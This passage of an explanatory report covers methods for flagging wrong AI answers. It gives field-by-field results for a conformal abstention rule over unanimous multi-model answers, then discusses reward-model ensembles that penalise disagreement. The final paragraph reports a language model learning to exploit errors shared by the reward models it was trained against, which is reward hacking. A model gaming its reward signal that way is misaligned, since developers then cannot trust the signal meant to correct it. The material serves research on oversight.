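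The table shows how often the rule did not act on unanimous answers after the final round of discussion, with α at 5%. The rule did not act when more than one option remained.

| Field | Wrong unanimous answers | Share refused | Correct unanimous answers | Share refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 335 | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
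| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| All eight fields | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

Overall, the rule blocked about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 correct ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with nearly 15% without the rule. A person would have to review about three blocked answers to find one mistake.

The results differ so much between fields because the rule includes only as many options as it needs to contain the truth 95% of the time. In mathematics, the models were right about 95% of the time, so single answers were almost enough and the rule rarely refused. In law, the models were often confidently wrong, so the sets had to include options with an average probability as low as 0.3%. The average set contained nearly seven of the ten options. When Wang and colleagues let the system act as soon as any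 round left a single option, it answered only 6.2% of the law questions. The guarantee doesn't cover this way of stopping, because it holds only for a round chosen in advance.

Much simpler rules caught nearly as many mistakes as the conformal rule. Refusing whenever the top option had an average probability below 95% stopped 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 26.8% of the correct ones. The conformal rule's advantages are that it comes with a guarantee and can give a reviewer a short list of options.

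The method also needs questions with known answers for calibration, and Wang and colleagues used half of theirs for this. Further training can change how confident the models are, so a developer would have to recalibrate after each update. This is especially important for models rewarded for agreement or confidence, because their probabilities would rise on wrong answers too, and an old threshold would let more of those answers through.

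### Disagreement among reward models

When a reward model provides the signal, a developer can train several and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested rewards based on this idea. One of them is

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. If five reward models give an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.112. With λ at 1, the reward is about 0.49, whereas an answer that gets 0.6 from all five keeps its 0.6. This needs no true answers once the reward models exist, but the developer has to train and run several of them.

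The method can't detect an error that all the models make. If a confident but wrong answer gets 0.9 from all five, the variance is zero and the answer keeps its full reward. The panel of evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment failed this way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with separate pretraining were harder to exploit than ones that differed only in their final training. But the separately pretrained models still shared some errors, which a language model trained against them learned to exploit.
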